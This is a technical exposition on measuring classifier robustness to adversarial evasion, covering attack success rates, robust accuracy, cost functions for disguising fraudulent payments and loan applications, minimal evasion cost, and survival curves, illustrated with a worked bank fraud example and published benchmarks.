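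Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 may still raise the success rate. Fraudulent payments with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, which the detector used to miss, become eligible, and many of them need only a slight change to fall below the new threshold. Suppose the detector now flags 900 fraudulent payments instead of 800. The attack succeeds for all 100 of the new ones and for 460 of the others, down from 480. The success rate rises from 60 to 62.2 percent, although the detector stops 340 payments under attack instead of 320. If the attacker tries every permitted change, lowering the threshold never lets through a payment that the detector used to stop. The success rate can still move in either direction because the set of eligible payments changes with the threshold.

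An evaluation should therefore state the threshold and the false-positive rate at that threshold. Sharing a threshold does not make models comparable, because their false-positive rates can still differ. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at 0.5 for four types of detector, but their accuracy and detection figures imply that logistic regression wrongly flagged about 5 percent of legitimate websites and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) about 2 percent. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of legitimate inputs.

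### Robust accuracy as the headline figure

Many researchers nevertheless prefer to rank models by robust accuracy, for good reasons. It gives a single ranking, and it is measured over all test inputs for every model, so nobody has to ask which inputs were eligible. The detector that stops flagging fragile payments gains nothing, because every error counts against the model, whether the attacker caused it or the model made it unprompted. For an owner who expects an attack on every input, robust accuracy is also the share of answers that will be right.

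Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no change within a fixed distance makes the classifier wrong. An unaltered image is at distance zero, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts against robust accuracy. They point out that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed. For the same reason, a measured success rate is a lower bound.

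RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy and reports clean accuracy beside it. Its best-known list covers CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and allows the attacker to change each colour value by at most 8/255 of the full range. The table shows four entries from this list. The identity gives their success rates.

| Place on the list | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
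|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.73% | 64.20% | 31.5% |
| 17 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 27.5% |
| 92 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27.0% |
| 93 | 92.80% | 29.35% | 68.4% |

The models ranked 16th and 17th have the same robust accuracy, but the 16th classifies five more of every 100 unaltered pictures correctly. It is therefore the better choice unless attackers alter every picture, in which case the two are equal. Choosing by success rate would favor the 17th model, because the 16th starts with more correct answers and the attack overturns a larger share of them.

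The order of places 92 and 93 is harder to defend. The model in place 92 misclassifies more than half of all unaltered pictures. By the formula for a mixture of altered and unaltered inputs, it classifies more pictures correctly than the model in place 93 only if attackers alter more than about 94 percent of the pictures. It does have a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24 percent, an advantage that is not counted in the ranking. The robust accuracy reported for the model in place 93 could still fall if someone finds a better attack.

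For models at the bottom of the list, robust accuracy is a poor measure of quality. An ordinary network trained without a defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78 percent and a robust accuracy of zero. A program that answered "cat" for every picture would have a robust accuracy of 10 percent, because one picture in ten is a cat and no attack could change its answer. It would rank above the ordinary network and five of the defended models. Any model whose correct answers can all be overturned has a robust accuracy of zero, whatever its clean accuracy.

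Robust accuracy also complicates comparisons between attacks. Researchers often plot it against the size of change that the attacker may make. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a smaller area under this curve indicates a stronger attack, but that the area also depends on the model's clean accuracy, where the curve starts. An attack on Model B could therefore look stronger than an equally effective attack on Model A. Dividing the whole curve by clean accuracy removes this effect, because the result is 1 − ASR, which starts at 1 for every model. The success rate formula that Cinà and colleagues print does not remove the effect, because it divides by all inputs.

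Robust accuracy is reasonable for ranking models if clean accuracy is reported beside it, but it cannot explain why a model fails. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones and does not merge accuracy and robustness into one number, because the trade-off between them has two dimensions. Bunzel adds that even the two numbers together do not show how much the defence reduced accuracy. A clean accuracy of 84 percent might be 2 or 10 points below that of an undefended model.

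### Comparing models on the same inputs

Restricting the success rate to eligible inputs removes the model's own errors from it, but each model is then tested on a different set of inputs. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks on a model's parameters rather than its inputs, uses the restricted rate to compare defences with different clean accuracies. This makes them only partly comparable, because an inaccurate model probably gets mostly easy inputs right, and those are often the hardest to disguise.

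Suppose that 600 of the bank's 1,000 fraudulent payments are blatant and 400 are subtle. Whichever detector the bank uses, fraudsters can disguise 10 percent of the blatant payments it flags and 70 percent of the subtle payments it flags. A crude detector flags only the 600 blatant payments, and the attack succeeds for 60 of them, or 10 percent. A thorough detector flags the same 600 and 300 of the subtle payments. The attack then succeeds for 60 blatant and 210 subtle payments, which is 270 of 900, or 30 percent.

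The crude detector appears three times as resistant as the thorough one, although neither is harder to evade on any given kind of payment. The thorough detector stops more fraud under attack, 630 payments compared with 540. The attack success rate against it is higher only because it catches payments that the crude detector misses even without an attack.

The remedy is to compare the models on the inputs that all of them classify correctly. In this example, those are the 600 blatant payments. The attack success rate on them is 10 percent for both detectors, so the detectors resist attack equally well on these payments.

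However, the common set contains only inputs that every model classifies correctly, so they tend to be easy. The thorough detector's rate falls from 30 to 10 percent when the evaluator drops the subtle payments, and a bank that relied on the lower figure would underestimate how often fraudsters can evade the detector. The crude detector's rate does not change, because every payment it flags is in the common set. An evaluator should therefore also report each model's rate on its own eligible inputs and state the size of the common set.

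The number of inputs that all the models classify correctly depends on how much their errors overlap. If two models have clean accuracies of 95 and 62 percent, both are right on at least 57 percent of the inputs and at most 62 percent. Adding another weak model can shrink this shared set further and change the results of models already in the comparison. An evaluator can limit this effect by comparing two models at a time.

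When all the models are accurate, the bias is likely to be small. Allagan and colleagues had four detectors that each caught between 90 and 95 percent of phishing sites, and they drew a sample of 300 from the sites that all four caught. For each detector, they found the same median cost of evasion on this sample as on its full set of eligible sites. The two medians could easily differ if the models had accuracies of 95 and 62 percent.

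### Fraud that needs no attack

Leaving out the classifier's initial errors makes the success rate a better measure of the attack, but those errors still cost the bank money. Of the 680 fraudulent payments that get through once fraudsters adapt, 200 would have got through unchanged. The fraudster receives the full value of those 200 and spends nothing on changing them. A fraudster who tests payments before using them, as in the setting of Kireev and colleagues, would find out that these get through before paying for a new card or email address.

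The three attack measures cover only eligible inputs, so they leave out the fraudulent payments that the bank misses without any attack. Robust accuracy counts these payments as failures, but it gives a missed payment of $20 the same weight as one of $2,000. The bank has to add up their value and report it separately.

Attacks on the detector that stops flagging the 480 fragile payments have a success rate of zero, so there is no average cost or utility to report. These measures therefore don't show that the same 680 payments still get through, or that fraudsters earn more from them because they no longer pay for disguises.

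## Assigning a cost to each change

To build a cost function c(x, x'), an evaluator lists the features that the attacker can change, sets a price for each change, and adds up the prices of all the changes that turn x into x'. If an input has m features and cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ') is the price of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ', the total is

c(x, x') = c₁(x₁, x₁') + … + cₘ(xₘ, xₘ').

An unchanged feature adds nothing to the total cost. Kireev and colleagues use costs of this form in their experiments. Their shortest list of costs is for the IEEE-CIS card transactions, where the attacker can change three features.

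| Feature | Price | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | software can disguise the device with little effort |
| Email domain | $0.20 | registering a new address takes longer and is hard to automate |
| Payment card type | $20 | approximate price of a new card on US darknet markets |

A fraudster who changes the device and the email domain pays $0.30, and one who also buys a card pays $20.30. No combination of changes costs more than $0.30 but less than $20. A budget of $1 therefore allows the same disguises as a budget of $10, and a budget of $30 allows the same disguises as no limit.

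This arithmetic can also expose errors in published results. Kireev and colleagues report that their greedy attack succeeds 56.6 percent of the time with a budget of $30 and 68.2 percent with no limit, but the two rates should be equal. When they let the search keep 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one, it succeeded only 56.0 and 56.5 percent of the time with no limit, so the 68.2 percent is probably a mistake.

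The list for the HomeCredit loan applications is longer. It has six groups.

| What the applicant changes | Number of features | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Details that take almost no effort, such as the email address or the hour of the application | 5 | $0.10 each |
| Stated income | 1 | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Phone numbers | 4 | $10 each, the price of a SIM card |
| Official records that can change temporarily, such as ownership of a car | 13 | $100 each |
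| Forged documents or permanent changes of status, such as a fake diploma | 3 | $1,000 each |
| Scores from outside credit agencies | 2 | $10,000 per operation |

An applicant who applies at a different hour, borrows the title to a car and buys a fake diploma pays $0.10 + $100 + $1,000 = $1,100.10. Many of these prices are rough guesses. For example, appearing to own a home costs the same $100 as appearing to own a car, although borrowing the title to a house is presumably much harder.

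### When prices do not add up

Adding up prices assumes that each change costs the same whatever else the attacker changes. For example, six of the $100 features in the HomeCredit list record whether the applicant's registered address, home and workplace are in the same region or the same city. Changing all six adds up to $600, but a single false address might change several of them at once, in which case the sum overstates what the attacker pays.

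Adding up the costs of individual changes can also underestimate their combined cost. A new device, a new email address and a new card may each look harmless, but a payment with all three might prompt the bank to call the customer. The risk of that call comes from the combination, so none of the three individual costs includes it.

When changes to several features share a cost, the evaluator can price the attacker's actions instead of the features. The evaluator lists "obtain a false address" as one action costing $100, records every feature it changes, and defines c(x, x') as the price of the cheapest set of actions that turns x into x'. This takes more work because someone has to find out which features change together.

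Some researchers limit each feature separately instead of adding up the costs of all the changes. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) rates the cost of each change as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating determines how far the attacker may move the feature, as a percentage of its largest value. Experts can often agree on these ratings when they cannot name a price in dollars. They can consider the money an attacker must invest, the loss of functions that the attack needs, and the risk of looking suspicious.

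Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits cannot represent the total cost of an attack, since the attacker may push every feature to its limit at once. Chen and colleagues do use a total cost when they test their models against an attacker who minimises it. They derive each feature's cost per unit of change from its limit, so if a low-cost feature may move twice as far as a medium-cost one, each unit of change costs half as much.

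### Direction and impossible changes

Many changes are easier to make in one direction than in the other. Chen and colleagues point out that removing a signature from a malicious program is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Similarly, an attacker can easily add unnecessary libraries to a program but cannot easily remove the ones it needs.

For a numeric feature, the evaluator can set one price per unit of increase, w⁺, and another per unit of decrease, w⁻. The cost is then

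w⁺ × (x' − x) if the value rises, and w⁻ × (x − x') if it falls.

If w⁺ and w⁻ are equal, this is the linear cost that Lowd and Meek used for each feature. Chen and colleagues rated the cost of increasing and decreasing each of 25 features of spam links on Twitter, and the two ratings differed for every feature. Spam links often pass through a chain of servers in different countries. Increasing the distance the chain covers has a negligible cost, but decreasing it has a high cost. Decreasing the number of tweets an account has sent has a lower cost than increasing it.

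Ignoring whether an attacker increases or decreases a feature can make a classifier look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four data points and a rule designed for an attacker who can change features equally in every direction. The rule classifies 75 percent of the points correctly against that attacker, but only 50 percent against one who can increase a feature more than they can decrease it.

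A change the attacker cannot make, such as rewriting the bank's own records, has infinite cost, so any disguise that requires it exceeds every budget. This has the same effect as leaving the disguise out of the feasible set. A very large finite cost works less well, because a simulated attacker with a large enough budget could still make the change.

Assigning infinite costs to changes in single features cannot rule out impossible combinations. For example, if an applicant's registered address is in the same region as their home, and their home is in the same region as their workplace, then the registered address and the workplace must also be in the same region. An application that contradicts this is impossible, but its total cost is still finite if each change has a finite cost, so the evaluator needs a separate check for such contradictions. Kireev and colleagues say they avoided features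 that depend on each other, but their HomeCredit list includes all three of these comparisons.

*FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial risk models, notes that fraud detection systems can often reject invalid inputs before they reach the model.

### The price of a better credit score

A fixed price per unit does not suit every numeric feature. Kireev and colleagues assume that applicants raise their credit scores by piggybacking, which means paying someone with good credit to share it. They also assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the donor has a score of 1. Each operation changes the applicant's score from x to the average of the two scores, (x + 1)/2.

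The formula for the cost follows from the applicant's distance from a perfect score. Before the operation this distance is 1 − x. Afterwards it is

1 − (x + 1)/2 = (1 − x)/2,

so each operation halves it. After n operations the new score x' satisfies

1 − x' = (1 − x)/2ⁿ.

Solving for n gives n = log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x')). If one operation costs C, the total cost is

c(x, x') = C × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x')).

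Kireev and colleagues set C at $10,000. Suppose an applicant wants to raise a score from 0.6 to 0.9. The distance from a perfect score has to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, a quarter of its original size. This takes log₂ 4 = 2 operations and costs $20,000. The first operation raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, and the second raises it to 0.9.

Equal improvements become more expensive as the score rises. Raising the score from 0.50 to 0.55 costs about $1,520, whereas raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 costs $10,000. A perfect score would take infinitely many operations, so its cost would be infinite.

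The formula also gives prices for fractions of an operation, which nobody can buy. Reaching 0.8 from 0.5 costs $13,219 according to the formula, but the applicant would have to buy two operations for $20,000 and would end up at 0.875. When Kireev and colleagues use the formula to train defences, they take its absolute value, so lowering a score costs as much as raising it. This is unrealistic because damaging one's own credit is easy, though few loan applicants would want to do it.

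They concede that the model is not fully realistic because they do not know how the agencies compute their scores. They use it to show that a cost function can handle prices that a distance cannot.

### Measures that need no price list

Assigning costs requires knowledge of the attacker's business, so many researchers prefer measures they can compute from the data alone. The most common is an L_p distance. Fast attack algorithms exist for it, and its results are easy to compare with earlier work. It also suits data such as images, whose features share one scale.

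L₂ distance can misstate the cost of changing a category when researchers encode categories as zeros and ones, usually with one column per category and a 1 in the column that applies. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching between any two categories always produces the same large distance. Two columns change by 1 each, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41. If the numeric features run from 0 to 1, moving one across its whole range produces a distance of only 1. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.4 could therefore change a payment from the smallest amount in the data to the largest, but could not switch to another device, even if switching cost only ten cents.

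An attack designed for images may also ignore what these columns mean. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that the HopSkipJump attack, run without constraints, put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can only hold 0 or 1. A version with constraints kept the categories valid.

Counting the changed features avoids having to choose a scale or treat categories specially. The count also partly reflects effort, since changing one feature usually involves fewer separate tasks than changing ten. But it ignores the size of each change and treats all features as equally expensive to change. The table compares two ways to disguise a card payment, using prices from Kireev and colleagues.

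| Disguise | Price | Features changed | L₂ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device type and new email domain | $0.30 | 2 | 2.00 |
| New payment card type | $20 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both measures rank the new card as the smaller change, although it costs 67 times as much.

Ben-Tov and colleagues combine size and number in CaFA, their attack on tabular models. For each ordered feature, such as an amount or an age, they divide the change δᵢ by the feature's range Rᵢ in the data. The first measure is the largest of these fractions,

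max |δᵢ|/Rᵢ.

By default, CaFA keeps the first measure, the largest change to any feature as a fraction of its range, at or below 1/30. If payments range from $0 to $3,000, the attacker may change the amount by at most $100. The attack then reduces the second measure, the number of changed features. It runs repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributed least to fooling the model, until it can make no further improvement. CaFA does not combine the two measures into a single total that an evaluator could compare with a budget in dollars.

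With this method, nobody has to assign costs for each new dataset. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried it on 11 real phishing websites, editing the addresses and code by hand to match the attack's output. They got up to about 55 percent of the sites past the detector. Because the changes to web addresses were small, they avoided possibly having to buy new domains, and because few features changed, they often had to edit only the links instead of several connected parts of a page. This suggests that the measures track effort, but it is an impression from 11 sites, not a count of hours or dollars. The range is also sensitive to outliers. With a single payment of $300,000 in the data, the same limit of 1/30 would allow changes of $10,000.

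He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, use four measures to compare attacks on tabular data:

- Proximity is the L_p distance between the original and the altered input.
- Sparsity is the number of features changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features normally vary together. They also report the share of altered inputs whose deviation exceeds a statistical threshold for outliers.
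- Sensitivity divides each change by the feature's standard deviation and adds up the results, so that a change counts for more in a feature that normally varies little.

If δ is the list of changes and V is the covariance matrix of the features, the Mahalanobis distance is √(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ). Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 3.16, although the L₂ distance is 1.41 in both cases. The second change is more likely to look strange to someone who knows the data.

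He and colleagues present all four as measures of imperceptibility. They are useful if a human reviewer or a second system looks for unusual inputs after the classifier has decided. On the Adult income data, nearly all the altered inputs from three attacks that limit the largest single change were outliers, compared with 14 to 46 percent for two attacks that minimise the L₂ distance. A fraudster may care about this difference, but it does not measure the financial cost of either kind of attack.

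Low values can also mean that the attack did nothing. On phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, one of the two distance-minimising attacks had a proximity of zero against logistic regression. He and colleagues count this in its favour, but according to their sparsity results, the attack had not changed any features.

Another possible unit is time. Allagan and colleagues measure changes to phishing websites by how long they take, because most phishing campaigns end within three days and an attacker cannot quickly give a site a long history, even with money. Time is a sensible unit for an attacker with a deadline, but dollars are more useful for one who works for profit, because the evaluator can subtract the cost from the attacker's earnings.

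### When the prices are wrong

A lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough for some purposes. Let c be the bank's estimate and c* the true cost, and suppose that c(x, x') ≤ c*(x, x') for every alteration. Any disguise within the attacker's budget ε satisfies c*(x, x') ≤ ε, so it also satisfies c(x, x') ≤ ε. If the detector withstands every disguise whose estimated cost is at most ε, it therefore withstands every disguise within the attacker's budget.

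The bound has to hold for every alteration, not just on average, because an attacker will look for changes that are cheaper than the bank believes. Even if the bank doesn't overestimate the cost of changing any single feature, it can overestimate the total when one action changes several features. For example, if a false address costs $100 and changes six features, the bank would be correct to price each feature at $100, but adding those prices would give $600 for a change that costs $100.

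If the bank overestimates the cost of a change, it may overlook disguises that attackers can afford. Suppose it assumes that fraudsters have a budget of $10 and that a card costs $20. It would conclude that nobody buys a card to disguise a payment. But if cards really cost $8, a fraudster could change all three features in the IEEE-CIS list for $8.30. A $30 budget allows the same changes at the original prices, so the success rate that Kireev and colleagues measured would rise from 45.3 to about 56.6 percent. If cards really cost $12, the success rate would not change, because a card would still be over the budget.

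Overestimating every price by a factor of 100 has the same effect as underestimating the attacker's budget by that factor. When Kireev and colleagues trained a HomeCredit model to resist attackers with $10 and then attacked it with a budget of $1,000, the attacker made a high profit. The same would happen if they had trained the model with the right budget but set every price 100 times too high.

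Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They study classifiers that are designed to account for people changing their features to be accepted, and that cannot be corrected after deployment. They prove that for any two cost functions in a broad class that weight the features differently, there is a dataset on which each cost function has a linear classifier that makes no errors under it, but a classifier that is perfect under one can be no better than a coin toss under the other. This holds even when the difference between the two cost functions is arbitrarily small.

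This result is compatible with the argument that a lower bound is enough, because the two concern different kinds of error. In the setting of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, honest people change their features too. A bank might require a credit score of 0.7 because it expects every reliable applicant with a score of 0.6 to raise it to 0.7. If raising a score costs more than the bank thought, these applicants stay at 0.6 and the bank wrongly rejects them. A low estimate of the cost still protects the bank from unreliable applicants, but it can make the classifier less accurate. The theorem also describes the worst case, since its proof uses data constructed to exploit the error in the costs.

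To address this, they choose a set of plausible cost functions and train the classifier to do as well as possible under the worst of them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) had already proposed this objective, using a set that contains the estimated cost and others near it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add algorithms that provably converge to the best solution. The set should be only as large as needed to contain the true cost, because their guarantees weaken as it grows.

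An evaluator can run a similar test without retraining by repeating the attack with different costs for each change. Allagan and colleagues ran several of these tests on a phishing detector built from gradient-boosted decision trees. With the original costs, the median cost of evading the detector was 2 units.

| Change in prices | Median cost |
|---|---|
| Double the price of superficial changes, such as edits to links | 4 |
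| Multiply the price of superficial changes by four | 8 |
| Halve or double the price of changes to infrastructure, such as web traffic | 2 |
| Multiply each price by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, 50 times | 2 |

The same three features were still changed most often when the cost assigned to superficial changes was multiplied by up to four. The conclusion that attackers rely on a few low-cost changes therefore holds even with a large error in those costs, but the median cost would not be reliable.

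They had classed a website's security certificate as a superficial feature, but this was doubtful, so they also tested moving it to a higher-cost group. With all 30 features in use, the median cost stayed at 2 because attackers could make other low-cost changes. In a model with only eight features, where most attacks depended on the certificate, the median rose to 3.

Random errors of up to 20 percent are a mild test for prices taken from darknet markets or chosen as examples. Finding the price at which the conclusion changes is more informative. For the bank with a $10 budget in mind, that card price is $10 if the fraudster needs only the card, and $9.70 if the fraudster also needs a new device and email address. The bank then only has to judge whether cards could be that cheap, which is easier than estimating their exact price.

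## Averaging the cost of successful attacks

The average cost of an attack is the mean amount that the attacker pays per success. Kireev and colleagues define it as

average cost = E[c(x, A(x)) | F(A(x)) ≠ y and F(x) = y],

where E stands for the mean over the test set, and the conditions after the bar keep only the eligible inputs on which the attack succeeds. An evaluator adds up the costs of the successful changes and divides by the number of successes.

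The attack on the bank's detector succeeds for 480 of the 800 flagged payments. Suppose that 300 of these disguises consist of a new device type and a new email domain, for $0.30, and that the other 180 also need a new card, for $20.30. The average cost is

(300 × $0.30 + 180 × $20.30) / 480 = $3,744 / 480 = $7.80.

No disguise costs close to the average of $7.80. The average is still useful for calculating the total fraudsters would spend (480 × $7.80 = $3,744). The median, the middle cost when all 480 are sorted, is $0.30 and better describes a typical disguise.

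The formula excludes failures because a failed attack returns the original payment, at a cost of zero. An average over all 800 payments would be $3,744/800 = $4.68, and an attack would look cheaper the more often it failed. He et al. average distances over all of an attack's outputs, so an attack that altered nothing in their speech data got a distance of zero. The same attack also left every feature unchanged against logistic regression on jm1, another of their datasets.

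### How a better defence can lower the average

Averaging over only the successful attacks creates a different problem, because a defence changes which attacks succeed. Suppose attackers can disguise four inputs at costs of 1, 2, 20 and 30, an average of 13.25. A new defence blocks the two most expensive disguises and leaves the other two unchanged. The success rate falls from 100 to 50 percent, and the average cost falls almost ninefold, to 1.5. Someone looking only at average cost would wrongly conclude that the defence made attacks less costly.

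If k successes have an average cost of m, blocking one that costs c changes the average to

(k × m − c)/(k − 1) = m + (m − c)/(k − 1).

The average therefore falls if the blocked attack cost more than m and rises if it cost less. A defence that blocked the disguises costing 1 and 2 would also halve the success rate, but it would raise the average to 25. The average can even rise because a classifier gets worse. If attackers could also disguise a fifth input at a cost of 50, the average would rise from 13.25 to 20.60.

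The bank would see the same effect if it started checking new cards so thoroughly that all 180 disguises with a card stopped working. The success rate would drop from 60 to 37.5 percent and the average cost from $7.80 to $0.30. To find out whether the remaining attacks became cheaper, an evaluator can look only at the 300 payments that fraudsters can disguise both before and after the change. Disguising these costs $0.30 on average in both cases, so the remaining attacks did not become cheaper.

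Averaging cost over successful attacks can also mislead when comparing attacks, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest inputs will have a low average cost. *DeepSearch* (2019), which presents an attack on image classifiers, compares average distances only between attacks with similar success rates. This is sensible, but attacks with equal success rates may still succeed on different inputs.

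The selection effect disappears when every attack succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the mean or median distance as the single figure to report for attacks without a budget, which should succeed every time. This works for images because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole picture. But a fraudster with unlimited money can still change only three features of a card payment, and the classifier may flag some payments regardless of those changes.

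### Why the budget matters

A larger budget allows more costly attacks to succeed, which raises the average cost of a success. The table shows how the bank's figures depend on the budget, assuming that the attack always finds the cheapest disguise.

| Budget | Payments disguised | Success rate | Average cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under $0.30 | 0 | 0% | none | none |
| $0.30 to $20.29 | 300 | 37.5% | $0.30 | $0.30 |
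| $20.30 or more | 480 | 60% | $7.80 | $0.30 |

A bank that tested its detector with a budget of $10 one year and $30 the next would find that the average cost of an attack had risen 26-fold, even if neither the detector nor the prices had changed.

The success rates of Kireev and colleagues on the IEEE-CIS data, 45.3 percent with a budget of $10 and 56.6 percent with $30, imply a similar jump. The attacks that succeed only with the larger budget all include a card and cost at least $20. They make up about a fifth of the successes at $30, so the average cost of a successful attack at that budget must be at least about $4, if the results for the three models are pooled.

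Kireev and colleagues plot the success rate and the average cost side by side for each budget. Readers can then tell whether the average is low because most inputs can be disguised at low cost or because only a few can be disguised at all.

### Minimal evasion cost

An attacker's cost depends on both the classifier and the search method. An attacker who stops at the first disguise within a $30 budget may buy a card when a new email address would have been enough. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares attacks on image classifiers by the average distance between the original and altered images, counting only successful attacks on images that were classified correctly to begin with. It leaves out two attacks that do not try to minimise this distance, because their averages would not be comparable.

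To measure the classifier instead of the search, an evaluator needs the minimal evasion cost (MEC) of each input:

MEC(x) = the lowest c(x, x') over all feasible x' with F(x') ≠ y.

If no feasible change makes the classifier misclassify x, MEC(x) is infinite. If the classifier already misclassifies x, MEC(x) is zero, but such inputs are not eligible.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) defines the minimum cost as an infimum, the largest number that is no greater than the cost of any successful attack. This differs from an ordinary minimum only when there is no lowest-cost attack. For example, if a detector flags every payment of $500 or more, a fraudster can pass with $499.99 or $499.999, and each smaller reduction costs less than the last. Real payments come in whole cents, so the bank can ignore this complication. Nelson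 and colleagues, like Lowd and Meek before them, look for the lowest cost of disguising one item that the attacker particularly wants to send. An evaluator computes this cost for every eligible input and obtains a distribution of costs.

When each feature has a limited number of values, uniform-cost search can find the minimal evasion cost exactly. The search keeps a list of altered inputs sorted by total cost, starting with only the original. It removes the lowest-cost entry and checks whether the classifier gets it wrong. If so, the search ends. Otherwise, it adds every version that differs from this entry by one further change and repeats the process. Because it checks entries in order of cost, the first success has the minimal cost. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features, so the method is practical mainly when low-cost evasions exist or the evaluator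 sets a maximum cost.

### Medians, quartiles and infinite costs

A few expensive attacks can raise the mean far above what most attacks cost. If 99 loan applicants each pay $0.10 to get past a classifier and one pays $10,000 to improve a credit score, the mean is about $100 and the median is $0.10. Quartiles, the costs a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list, show more of the distribution. For the bank's 480 disguises, the lower quartile is $0.30 and the upper quartile is $20.30, which at least shows that one group is expensive.

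With so few possible prices, the median can also change abruptly. If the bank blocked 119 of the 300 cheap disguises, the median would stay at $0.30, but if it blocked 121, the median would jump to $20.30. When attacks have only a few possible prices, an evaluator should report how many succeed at each price.

Medians and quartiles over successes still leave out the inputs on which every attack fails. The minimal evasion cost of these inputs is infinite, so it can't be averaged, but it can be placed at the end of a sorted list. Of the bank's 800 eligible payments, 300 then cost $0.30 to disguise, 180 cost $20.30 and 320 have an infinite cost. The median is $20.30, because the 400th and 401st payments both need a card. If the bank blocked every disguise that needs a card, 500 payments would have an infinite cost. The median would then rise to infinity, whereas the average over successes would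 fall even though evasion had become harder.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used this method for classifiers of handwritten digits. They counted failed attacks as infinite and digits misclassified before any attack as zero. They reported the median because outliers barely affect it and it requires no choice of budget. Including the zeros makes the result depend on clean accuracy again. For the bank, the 200 missed payments would count as $0, and the two middle payments of the 1,000 fraudulent ones would cost $0.30 and $20.30.

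A median that includes failures can still hide differences in the success rate. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compares attacks on image classifiers and takes the median distance from a curve, at the point where half of the classifier's answers are still correct. Against one model, an attack called FMN had a lower median distance than the paper's own attack but also a lower success rate. An attack that brings accuracy down to 50% at a small distance has a low median even if it fails on the hardest inputs.

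### Survival curves

A curve can show the whole distribution of costs. Allagan and colleagues call theirs an evasion survival curve:

S(B) = Pr[MEC(x) > B | F(x) = y].

S(B) is the share of eligible inputs that an attacker with budget B cannot disguise. If the attack finds an affordable disguise whenever one exists, S(B) equals 1 minus the attack success rate at that budget. The bank's curve starts at 100 percent, drops to 62.5 percent at $0.30 and to 40 percent at $20.30, and then stays level. Each drop equals the share of payments whose cheapest disguise costs that amount, and the remaining 40 percent are payments that no budget can disguise.

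Researchers on image classifiers draw almost the same curve with distance in place of cost. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed it as a replacement for results at a single distance. Their successors Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, examined 22 papers from three major conferences and found that 12 reported only one distance per dataset and distance measure. Only five considered the full range. Their curve shows the share of all test inputs that are wrong within each distance, so it starts at the classifier's ordinary error rate. If a is clean accuracy, the two curves are related by

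share wrong at budget B = 1 − a × S(B).

Comparing two classifiers at a single budget can be misleading because their error curves may cross. Risse and colleagues compared four defences on small colour photographs. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range, a model with standard adversarial training (training on attacked examples) had the lowest error, 38 percent. At 8/255 it had the highest, 92 percent, and a model trained with a different loss function had the lowest, 73 percent. Researchers had routinely used distances of this size. Schott and colleagues found that a limit of 0.30 favoured an established defence for digits, whereas 0.35 would have favoured one of their own models.

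Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can happen at any distances. For any two sets of distances that do not overlap, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has the lower error throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. The proof relies on constructed data, so it does not show how often curves cross in practice. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found frequent changes of rank among published defences. When they varied the limit on L₂ distance for one set of photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On a larger collection of photographs, with a limit on the largest single change, all 10 models moved by at least two places.

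The curve can also show that a defence works only up to the budget its designers planned for. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the curve became steeper or flatter at about the distance used in training, which they considered a possible sign that training had moved many inputs just beyond that distance. The bank's equivalent would be a detector that stops every disguise costing up to $10 but fails against many that cost $10.50.

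### The area under the curve

To rank classifiers without choosing one budget, an evaluator can compute the area under S(B) up to a maximum budget B_max and divide it by B_max:

normalised area = (1/B_max) × ∫ S(B) dB, from 0 to B_max.

Each input counts towards the curve until the budget reaches its minimal evasion cost, so it adds that cost to the area, or B_max if no attack within the maximum succeeds. The area is therefore the average cost over all eligible inputs, with failures set to B_max. Dividing by B_max puts it on a scale from 0, where every attack succeeds at zero cost, to 1, where no attack succeeds within B_max.

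With a maximum of $30, the bank's normalised area is

(300 × $0.30 + 180 × $20.30 + 320 × $30) / (800 × $30) = 0.556.

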